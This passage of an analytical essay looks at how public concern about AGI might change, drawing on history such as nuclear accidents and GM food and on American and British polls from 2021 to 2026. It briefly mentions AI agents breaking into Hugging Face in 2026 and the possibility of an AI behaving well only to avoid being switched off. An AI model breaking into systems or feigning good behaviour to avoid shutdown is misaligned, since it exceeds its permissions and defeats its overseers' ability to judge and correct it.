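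The benefit of IVF was easy to picture, and only couples who wanted the treatment had to accept its risks. One of the main fears was that IVF might produce children with serious defects, so the first healthy baby was evidence against it, and each later healthy birth added more. These births had no bearing on religious objections, and the Catholic Church still opposes IVF. Similarly, a successful first year with AGI would be evidence against the fear that it will fail at once, but not against the fear that it will turn on people later.

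### Attention that fades

Concern can also drop out of view because people get tired of a subject. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem tends to go through five stages. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list them as follows:

1. The problem exists, but the public has not taken it up.
2. People discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it.
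3. They realise what real progress would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters a "post-problem" stage.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood tested it against 2,071 changes to the organisation of the American government between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak. Activity then declined but stayed above its old level, and in five areas where they could compare the two periods, it was 66% higher after the peak decade than before. A brief period of alarm can leave behind agencies that keep working on the problem after most people have stopped thinking about it.

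Downs's main example was the environment. In 1965, 17% of Americans chose pollution as one of the three problems that most needed the government's attention, and by 1970 the figure was 53%. The issue then largely disappeared from the problems people named when pollsters gave them no list, as Downs would have predicted. But Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reports that worry still grew, with the share who called air pollution "very serious" rising from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976. A drop in AI's ranking among national problems would therefore be poor evidence that people felt safer.

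Public alarm about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, faded more completely. Scientists in the field paused some experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. The alarm spread after the meeting. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress later considered several bills but passed none. No modified microbe caused an outbreak, and officials began to relax the rules within a few years. Human insulin made with the technique went on sale in 1982.

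Fading attention was part of the reason, but the scientists who had raised the alarm also became less worried as evidence accumulated, and patients began to benefit. The precautions may also have contributed to the good record. If AGI follows this path, researchers will have to conclude that their earlier worries were exaggerated and say so in public.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The number of deaths a technology causes is a poor guide to how much people fear it. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised research in which people rated dozens of hazards on features such as how new they were and whether people could control them. The two qualities that stood out were dread, which people feel towards hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and forced on them, and unfamiliarity, which is greatest for new hazards whose effects are delayed or hard to see. The more people dreaded a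 hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly.

In one study, American students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth, because their rankings followed expected annual deaths more closely. Poor arithmetic alone does not explain the public's ranking. Someone can know that reactors have killed few people and still object to a small chance of an enormous accident that they cannot prevent.

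Driverless cars are less catastrophic, but they were unfamiliar to almost everyone in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Surveys by the American Automobile Association found that in late 2017, 63% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. This rose to 73% the month after the crash and was still 71% in early 2019. A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, five days after Herzberg's death, may also have contributed to the rise.

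Fear had been even higher in early 2017, at 78%, so the crash mostly reversed a recent decline. About 100 people died on American roads on an average day in 2018, yet this did not make drivers afraid of ordinary cars. Very few respondents had ridden in a driverless car, so most had no experience of their own to weigh against the news of the crash. Such experience might have protected the technology's reputation, as it does for ordinary cars.

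### Small events as signals of larger danger

An accident also changes opinion because of what it suggests about future accidents. Kasperson and colleagues (1988) criticise the technical definition of risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By that definition, people should be indifferent between a likely small accident and an unlikely huge one if the expected harm is equal. In practice, they also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could be catastrophic.

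Kasperson and colleagues call the wider process the social amplification of risk. Journalists, campaigners, officials and neighbours pass on news of an event and add their own interpretations, which can make it seem more or less serious. People then respond by avoiding a product, demanding new rules or losing trust in an industry, and these responses can do more damage than the event. A minor accident in a poorly understood system can matter more than a train crash that kills many people, because people think they understand trains.

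Concern about a technology can rise without any proven disaster, as it did with genetically modified food in Europe. Opposition to it grew by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). Supermarkets removed it from their shelves, and national bans led to an effective EU-wide moratorium. AI Impacts links the change to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, two events that had little to do with modified crops. Mad cow disease had spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other animals, and the cloning of Dolly harmed nobody.

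Campaigners had been organising since the 1980s and were ready to use both events. Europeans had also learned to doubt official assurances about food after mad cow disease. Most of the benefits of modified crops went to farmers and seed companies, and shoppers could not easily avoid the crops without labels. The change lasted, and in a 2010 EU survey, opponents of modified food still outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

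The timing does not prove that the two events caused the backlash. Americans also heard about both events but objected much less to modified food. Even so, the case suggests that concern about AGI could rise without an AGI doing something terrible. A scandal involving a weaker AI system, or even a different technology, could raise concern if people already distrusted the companies involved.

### Trust

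Trust usually takes longer to build than to lose. In a study published in 1993, Slovic asked students how much each of 45 invented news events would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant. Bad news changed their ratings much more than good news. Safe operation rarely produces an event as definite as an accident.

Japan's experience after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 fits this pattern. An earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the plant's cooling systems, and more than 150,000 people had to leave the area. A year later, 70% of Japanese people wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, a much larger share than in the weeks after the accident (Pew Research Center, 2012). Eight in ten thought the government had handled the disaster badly. The country had also begun to manage without its reactors, which may have made them seem less necessary.

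Trust sometimes survives an accident. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, West German officials gave contradictory advice about fallout, yet 60% or so of Germans in one survey found the federal government at least partly trustworthy on the subject. Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* reports that almost a third trusted both supporters and opponents of nuclear power, apparently because they thought each side was telling part of the truth. In France and Italy, 70% or more distrusted their governments, but trust there had been low before the accident.

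### How long nuclear accidents changed opinion

Chernobyl affected public opinion much more than Three Mile Island did, and the effect varied widely between countries. Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared polls from 11 countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, but by only 12 in France and 6 in the United States. A year later, almost half of the increase remained. In Yugoslavia, opposition rose from 42% to 78%, then fell to about 66%.

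Opposition rose most in countries where people had received the highest average dose of radiation, with a correlation of 0.82. Hohenemser and Renn conclude that the public response was surprisingly rational. That is true of the differences between countries, but the doses were small everywhere. Hohenemser and Renn estimate that even in Poland, one of the worst-affected countries, the radiation raised the average person's risk of dying from cancer by 4 to 8 in 100,000. Countries with more fallout also tended to impose more restrictions on food, which may have alarmed people as much as the radiation did.

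The effect also depended on how many people had already made up their minds. Hohenemser and Renn found that supporters often wavered after an accident and later returned to their old view, while undecided people tended to become opponents and stay opposed. Renn reports that after Three Mile Island, opinion in Germany, France and Britain recovered within a year, but people in Spain and Italy, where many had been undecided, became more sceptical and stayed that way. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* found that French opposition, if anything, fell after the accident, although 76% of French people considered it serious or catastrophic. An early AGI accident might therefore have its most lasting effect on people who had no firm view of AI.

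Attitudes toward a technology can partly recover after an accident and then worsen again. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) reports surveys of the same Dutch citizens before and after the accident. Their attitudes were more negative a month after the accident and then softened, but by the end of 1987 they were more negative than at any earlier point in the study. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe had risen steadily since the accident. Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet (1995) report that about 60% of the Dutch still had a negative view of large-scale nuclear power in 1993.

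Experts disagree about how Chernobyl affected American opinion of nuclear power. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* says the accident turned an ambivalent public into firm opponents. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* describes an analysis of 26 years of polls that found Chernobyl had little effect and that most of the change came in the early 1980s, during the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. The six-point rise that Hohenemser and Renn found fits the second account better.

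After Fukushima, the same country could appear to support or oppose nuclear power depending on the question. In April 2011, 64% of Americans opposed building new reactors, according to Ramana (2011). A month later, an international survey described in Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Opposition to nuclear power grows after Fukushima disaster* (2011) found that more Americans supported nuclear power than opposed it, while only 19% of Germans supported it. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), which covered 23 countries, found that opposition to new plants had grown since 2005 in most of the countries it had tracked, but had changed little in Britain or the United States.

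Some of the apparent drop in support for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident came from faulty memory. In a 47-country survey reported by the magazine Together, support fell from 57% before the accident to 49% afterwards, but respondents gave both answers after the accident. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, compared these answers with polls from before the accident and found that people overestimate how much they have changed their minds. They also found that a country's earlier attitudes to nuclear power, including its response to Chernobyl, explained its reaction to Fukushima better than physical facts such as its distance from Japan. To measure the effect of AGI on public opinion, pollsters would need to survey people before its first deployment.

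Public support for nuclear power did not necessarily rise when its safety record improved. In a 1999 poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, 60% of Americans thought nuclear plants had become safer, but support had fallen by 10 percentage points in ten years, to 45%. Half still expected a serious accident in the United States, the same share as in 1989. Support rose to 62% in 2010, then fell to 44% in 2016. Gallup attributes that drop mainly to cheap oil and gas rather than fear of accidents. People may be less willing to accept a technology's risks when they need it less.

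### Which technology AGI would resemble

The table compares AGI with these technologies on five features that could affect concern. The entries for AGI assume that companies sell it much as they sell AI today.

| Feature | Nuclear power | IVF | Recombinant DNA | Modified food | Driverless cars | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday benefit | Electricity like any other | A child, for some couples | Medicines, after some years | Little that shoppers notice | Convenient travel | Help with most intellectual work |
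| Visible use | Plants are visible, their electricity is not | Mostly private | Inside laboratories | Hidden without labels | On public roads | Visible in products, hidden inside companies |
| Exposure | Imposed on people nearby | Chosen by the couple | Imposed on people near laboratories | Hard to avoid without labels | Imposed on other road users | Chosen by some users, imposed on everyone else |
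| Ownership | Governments and large utilities | Many clinics | Universities, then companies | A few large seed companies | A few companies | A few companies |
| Effect on jobs | Creates some locally | Small | Small | Small | Threatens drivers | Threatens many occupations |

AGI would benefit people personally, as IVF does, but it would also impose risks on people who hadn't chosen them, as nuclear power does. People who chose to use it and found it helpful would probably come to see it as safer, whether or not it was. Those who got little from it would still be exposed to any accident, and they would have reason to resent the few companies that profited. Average concern might hardly change, even as the two groups grew further apart in how concerned they were.

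History is least helpful on the question of jobs. None of the technologies in the table threatened more than a small part of the workforce, and driverless cars had replaced very few drivers by 2018. The history of nuclear power or IVF has no close counterpart to the bookkeeper who likes her AI agent but has watched two colleagues lose their jobs.

The comparison is also weak because none of these technologies became more capable by the month. The buttons in the Israeli experiment had fixed odds, so someone who kept pressing them would eventually have learned them. AI users may instead become comfortable with one model just as a more dangerous one replaces it. Rapid change could also keep people from getting comfortable with AI at all, if each new model seemed unfamiliar.

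None of these technologies acted on its own initiative. Driverless cars make decisions, but only about driving. A reactor has no aims and cannot behave well just to avoid being switched off, so engineers can treat a near miss as evidence of a fault. With AGI, people would have to judge whether a mistake was an accident or a sign of what the system was trying to do. They might also grow fond of a system that talks to them every day, and if liking a technology makes its risks seem smaller, they could find it more reassuring than a power station.

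## What surveys show about public concern from 2021 to 2026

By March 2026, 22% of Americans used AI tools regularly and another 43% had tried them, according to YouGov, an online polling company. Most of these tools fell short of AGI, so polls about them only partly test how people would react to a first deployment of advanced AI. The polls can still show whether people worried less as AI spread, and whether they worried more after AI agents broke into real companies in the summer of 2026.

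### The questions pollsters have repeated

The best evidence of a trend comes from pollsters who ask the same question repeatedly. Pew Research Center has done so since 2021, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports its latest results. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) covers surveys that Gallup runs with Bentley University. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2025) describes an April 2025 telephone poll, and the university repeated some of its questions in March and September 2026.

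YouGov first asked about human extinction in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and asked again three years later (YouGov, 2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of interviews with mostly the same people. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a question that Reuters and the pollster Ipsos have asked since March 2026. All figures in the table are for American adults.

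| Pollster | Answer counted | Respondents | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and Park) | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 3,488 in 2026, recruited at random | 2021: 37%; 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% |
| Gallup and Bentley | AI does more harm than good | 3,270 in 2026, recruited at random | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; May 2026: 39% |
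| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life | 1,562 in 2025 and 1,397 in March 2026, random phone numbers | April 2025: 44%; March 2026: 55%; September 2026: 53% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 20,810 in April 2023, 1,099 in 2026, online volunteers | April 2023: 46%; November 2023: 43%; December 2024: 36%; March 2025: 37%; June 2025: 43%; April 2026: 45% |
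| YouGov | The effects of AI on society will be negative | 1,099 in 2026, online volunteers | December 2024: 34%; March 2025: 40%; June 2025: 47%; April 2026: 46% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the United States over ten years will be negative | 1,330 in the first round and 1,320 in the second, recruited at random | February–March 2026: 42%; June–July 2026: 39% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 1,277 in September, online | August 2026: 36%; September 2026: 39% |

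Levels of concern differ between surveys partly because the answer options differ. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer in 2026. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick a side or give no opinion, which helps explain why more of them chose harm. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples and finds more negative than positive views in all of them, despite differences in wording.

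Roser leaves out polls of volunteers, such as YouGov's, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found only 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. Changes over time in YouGov's results are more reliable than the levels, because its method has stayed broadly the same. Even so, two of its polls of about 1,100 people can differ by five points by chance alone.

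Concern rose sharply only once in Pew's surveys, by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were becoming widely known. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The different wording probably doesn't explain the rise, because the 2021 and 2022 results were almost the same. Over the next three years, the share of concerned Americans stayed between 50% and 52%, even as AI became far more capable. The arrival of a new kind of AI seems to have changed opinion more than years of later improvement.

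### Whether familiarity reassures

In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI fell by nine points from 2023 to 2025, then rose by eight points by 2026. The fall is consistent with people worrying less as they get to know AI, but familiarity also kept growing while concern rose. In 2026, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. If familiarity does reassure people, the effect was too weak to outweigh whatever else happened in the last year. The earlier fall may also have had a different cause, such as the shock of 2023 wearing off.

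The strongest evidence against the idea that familiarity explains the fall comes from young adults. Among people under 30, the share who saw more harm than good from AI rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025, while the country as a whole became less negative, and then reached 47% in 2026. Young adults are also more familiar with AI than most people. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 64% of the youngest generation said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers.

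The share of respondents concerned about extinction also fell and then recovered. It was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), 36% a year later according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website, and 43% again by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The share expecting AI to harm society rose faster, from 34% to 47% in about six months. This rise came a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, so news of escaping agents cannot have caused it.

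It is unclear why Pew's results hardly moved while Gallup's fell and rose. Someone could tell Pew in all three years that they were more concerned than excited about AI, but change their answer to Gallup about whether its harms outweigh its benefits. Gallup's respondents also became more pessimistic about jobs and less trusting of business between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that people were reacting to what companies might do with AI as well as to the technology itself.

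The rise in Quinnipiac's polls from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026 partly reflects people forming an opinion for the first time. The share with no opinion fell by seven points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four. Greater familiarity with AI can therefore increase measured concern even if no supporters become critics.

### Before and after the break-in

To measure how the break-in changed opinion, a pollster would need to question the same people just before and just after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI said its models were responsible. Annenberg's interviews provide a good baseline, but the second round ended on 19 July, too early to capture the reaction to OpenAI's disclosure. People's expectations of AI had barely changed since the spring. Among those interviewed twice, the share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin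 of error.

Quinnipiac asked its question about daily life before and after the break-in, and the result barely changed, going from 55% in March to 53% in September. If the September poll was about as precise as the March one, the true change could be between a fall of seven points and a rise of three, which rules out a large rise in this kind of concern. But the break-in did not affect most people's daily lives, so someone could have found it alarming and still given the same answer as in March.

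Reuters called its September figure a new high, but the rise from 36% to 39% is within the margin of error for comparing two such polls. The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so the comparison does not capture the first reaction to it. If the rise is real, September's resignations and warnings are as likely a cause as the break-in. In the same poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development.

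In the autumn, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac has no earlier result for this question. The closest baseline is YouGov's spring question about extinction, which found 45% concerned. The 28-point difference could come from the wording, the way each pollster reached people, or a real change in concern over the summer.

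Part of the difference between the YouGov and Quinnipiac results comes from people who were unsure. In YouGov's online poll, 18% chose "not sure", while only about 2% of the people Quinnipiac interviewed by telephone gave no answer. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which reduces the difference to 20 points.

Quinnipiac's wording is also easier to agree with. Quinnipiac asks whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, whereas YouGov asks whether AI "will cause the end of the human race". Someone who thinks disaster is possible but unlikely could be concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and not in YouGov's. Quinnipiac's respondents also express a lot of concern about AI in general. In March, before any of the summer's incidents, 80% said they were concerned about AI. That included 38% who were very concerned, the same share that was very concerned about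 human survival in September.

YouGov's September results limit how much of the 28-point difference could be real change. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about extinction. The national figure was therefore at most 61%, unless moderates and people with no stated ideology were more worried than liberals. At 61%, a real change since April would explain 16 of the 28 points. If liberals, moderates and conservatives were about equal in number and moderates fell midway between the other two, the national figure would be about 52%, seven points higher than in April.

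Concern about extinction therefore probably rose over the summer, but by much less than the difference between 45% and 73%. Any rise could not be attributed to the break-in alone, because between the spring and late September, OpenAI also released Astra, several researchers issued public warnings, and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

### What an extinction question measures

Small changes in wording may have little effect on survey results. Later in April 2023, YouGov reworded its extinction question slightly and again found 46% concerned. But results depend heavily on the kind of question asked. When YouGov (2025) asked people in August to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 16% chose AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI causing extinction.

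Answers to "How concerned are you?" depend on both how likely people think an event is and how bad they think it would be. A person who gives extinction from AI a 1% chance may reasonably be very concerned about it and still think nuclear war is a more likely cause of extinction. Questions about probability produce even lower figures. One survey of American adults estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

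Some answers are also hard to reconcile. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI a little later. The difference could be chance, or the word "AI" may bring a disaster to mind more readily than "technology" does.

### What people are worried about

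Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. Respondents had to choose one, so the 33% does not include everyone who fears autonomous AI. The result suggests that even a long record of AGI obeying its operators would not reduce the more common fear, that people will use AI to do harm.

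YouGov found a similar pattern when it asked about specific worries in spring 2026. Deepfakes came first, with 63% very concerned, followed by a decline of human oversight in decision-making, at 57%. Political propaganda and the loss of privacy were also near the top. Only 18% were very concerned about extinction. Many people seem to worry about humans losing control of decisions without expecting this to kill everyone.

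More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup and Quinnipiac also recorded rises. In March 2026, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with a job were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, up nine points from a year earlier. In YouGov's polls, by contrast, the share of workers worried about losing their job, hours or pay to AI has stayed between 34% and 36% since July 2023.

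The same gap appears in expectations of AI in general. In YouGov's spring poll, 46% thought AI would be bad for society, while 28% thought it would be bad for their own lives. People can judge AI's effect on their own lives partly from experience, but they depend on the news and other people to judge its effect on society. A useful AGI might reassure them about their own lives without changing their minds about society.

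Distrust of AI companies is widespread. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 73% of Reuters' respondents thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, lower than in 2025 but higher than in 2023 or 2024. This distrust limits how far a good safety record could reassure the public, because the companies would hold most of the evidence for it.

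The largest change Annenberg measured in 2026 was in opposition to new data centres in people's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% between its two rounds, while expectations of AI's overall impact stayed the same. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as one of their reasons. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which more people named higher electricity costs as their main concern than named job losses. If a first deployment of AGI led companies to build many more data centres, hostility to AI could grow even if the system itself worked safely.

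### Users and non-users

People who use AI are much more positive about it than people who do not. YouGov's March 2026 poll asked what effect AI would have on society:

| Experience of AI | Expect mostly or entirely positive effects | Expect mostly or entirely negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 39% | 26% |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 14% | 51% |
| Have only seen others use it | 4% | 62% |
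| Have neither used it nor seen it used | 2% | 60% |

People who already like AI are more likely to start using it, and people who come to dislike it may stop. These effects would produce the same table even if using AI changed nobody's mind, so the table doesn't show that using AI makes people like it.

Some of this sorting may have occurred between Annenberg's two rounds. The share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Negative expectations rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. This is what would happen if disappointed users stopped using AI. The groups are small enough that chance could explain much of the change, but the example shows how users' average opinion can improve while public opinion stays the same.

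Income could also explain both people's use of AI and their optimism about it. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 35% of people with household incomes above $200,000 used AI tools very often, compared with 10% of those below $50,000. The richer group was also far more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. Wealthier people may have jobs in which AI is useful and savings to fall back on if it replaces them.

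People who say they know a great deal about AI are more worried than others in some ways. In the YouGov poll from late 2024 that MarketingProfs describes, 49% of this group were concerned about AI causing extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, but they were also more likely to be very excited about it. People who know AI well may find it helpful today and also take its future dangers more seriously because they see how capable it is.

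Researchers could test whether using AI reduces fear of it by giving AI tools to a random selection of people who do not have them, then comparing their opinions a few months later with those of people who were not selected. They could also follow the same people over time and compare those who took up AI with similar people who did not. Both methods would measure only the effect of personal use, but a first deployment of AGI would also affect people through their employers and the news.

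### Young adults

The national share of adults more concerned than excited about AI has held steady in Pew's surveys since 2023, but opinion has shifted within age groups. The share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

Young adults' worry is growing, and fear for their careers is a likely reason. Pew found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In May 2026, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on. Young adults have also lost trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup reports that 41% have no trust at all, up from 29% in 2025.

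Poll results conflict on some differences between age groups. Quinnipiac found the youngest generation the most pessimistic about jobs, while CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. YouGov's May poll found that 64% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over. By October, Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported more concern among the young than among people over 60. The last two polls used different samples, so this may not be a real reversal.

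### A widening gap between the parties

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of American liberals and 45% of American conservatives were concerned about human extinction from AI. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and fallen to 44% among conservatives. This split seems to be recent, since in October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological research, found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI.

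Republicans are often worried about AI too, but less intensely than Democrats, so the size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March how concerned people were about AI, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said "very", but the gap shrank to 11 points when "somewhat" was included. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks were very serious.

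Party leaders may have contributed to the split, since Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. But Quinnipiac had found a large gap six months before his best-known comments, which he made in mid-September. Liberals may also distrust AI companies for reasons unrelated to extinction and have become more willing to believe the worst about what those companies build.

If the gap between the parties keeps growing, the same evidence from a first deployment could move them in different directions, as happened with climate change. Democrats and Republicans still agree fairly broadly on what to do. The Associated Press reports that about eight in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

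### Britain

The British public reacted more visibly than the American public to the first wave of warnings about AI. Just after experts published their statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, YouGov (2023) found that the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival had jumped by ten points. YouGov had tracked the question for six years. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* again reported growing worry after a week of public warnings.

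As in the United States, people's answers depend on the format of the question. When another survey asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction without giving them a list, only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. The British and American polls do not cover China, the other leading AI developer, where people might react quite differently to a first deployment.

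### Strong support for limits, low salience

Most Americans say they want slower or safer AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Reuters found that 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

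This support began before the events of 2026. In April 2023, 69% of Americans in one survey supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Comparing different pollsters' questions about the speed of AI development can produce an apparent trend in either direction. A Fox News poll reported by RealClearPolling found that 59% thought AI was moving too fast in January 2026, YouGov found 71% in May, and the Associated Press found 64% in October. Comparing only the January and October polls would suggest that concern rose over the year, while comparing only the May and October polls would suggest that it fell after the break-in.

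Few voters treated AI as a priority. In a poll from May and June 2026 by The Argument, an American political magazine, roughly a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Some of those who thought extinction was likely may have ranked other issues higher because they believed that no politician could do anything about it, or that it was too far off to affect their vote. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement without giving it much thought.

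An issue with low salience can become more important to voters after a major event. In a discussion of the poll, Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, another participant, worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care as much about AI.
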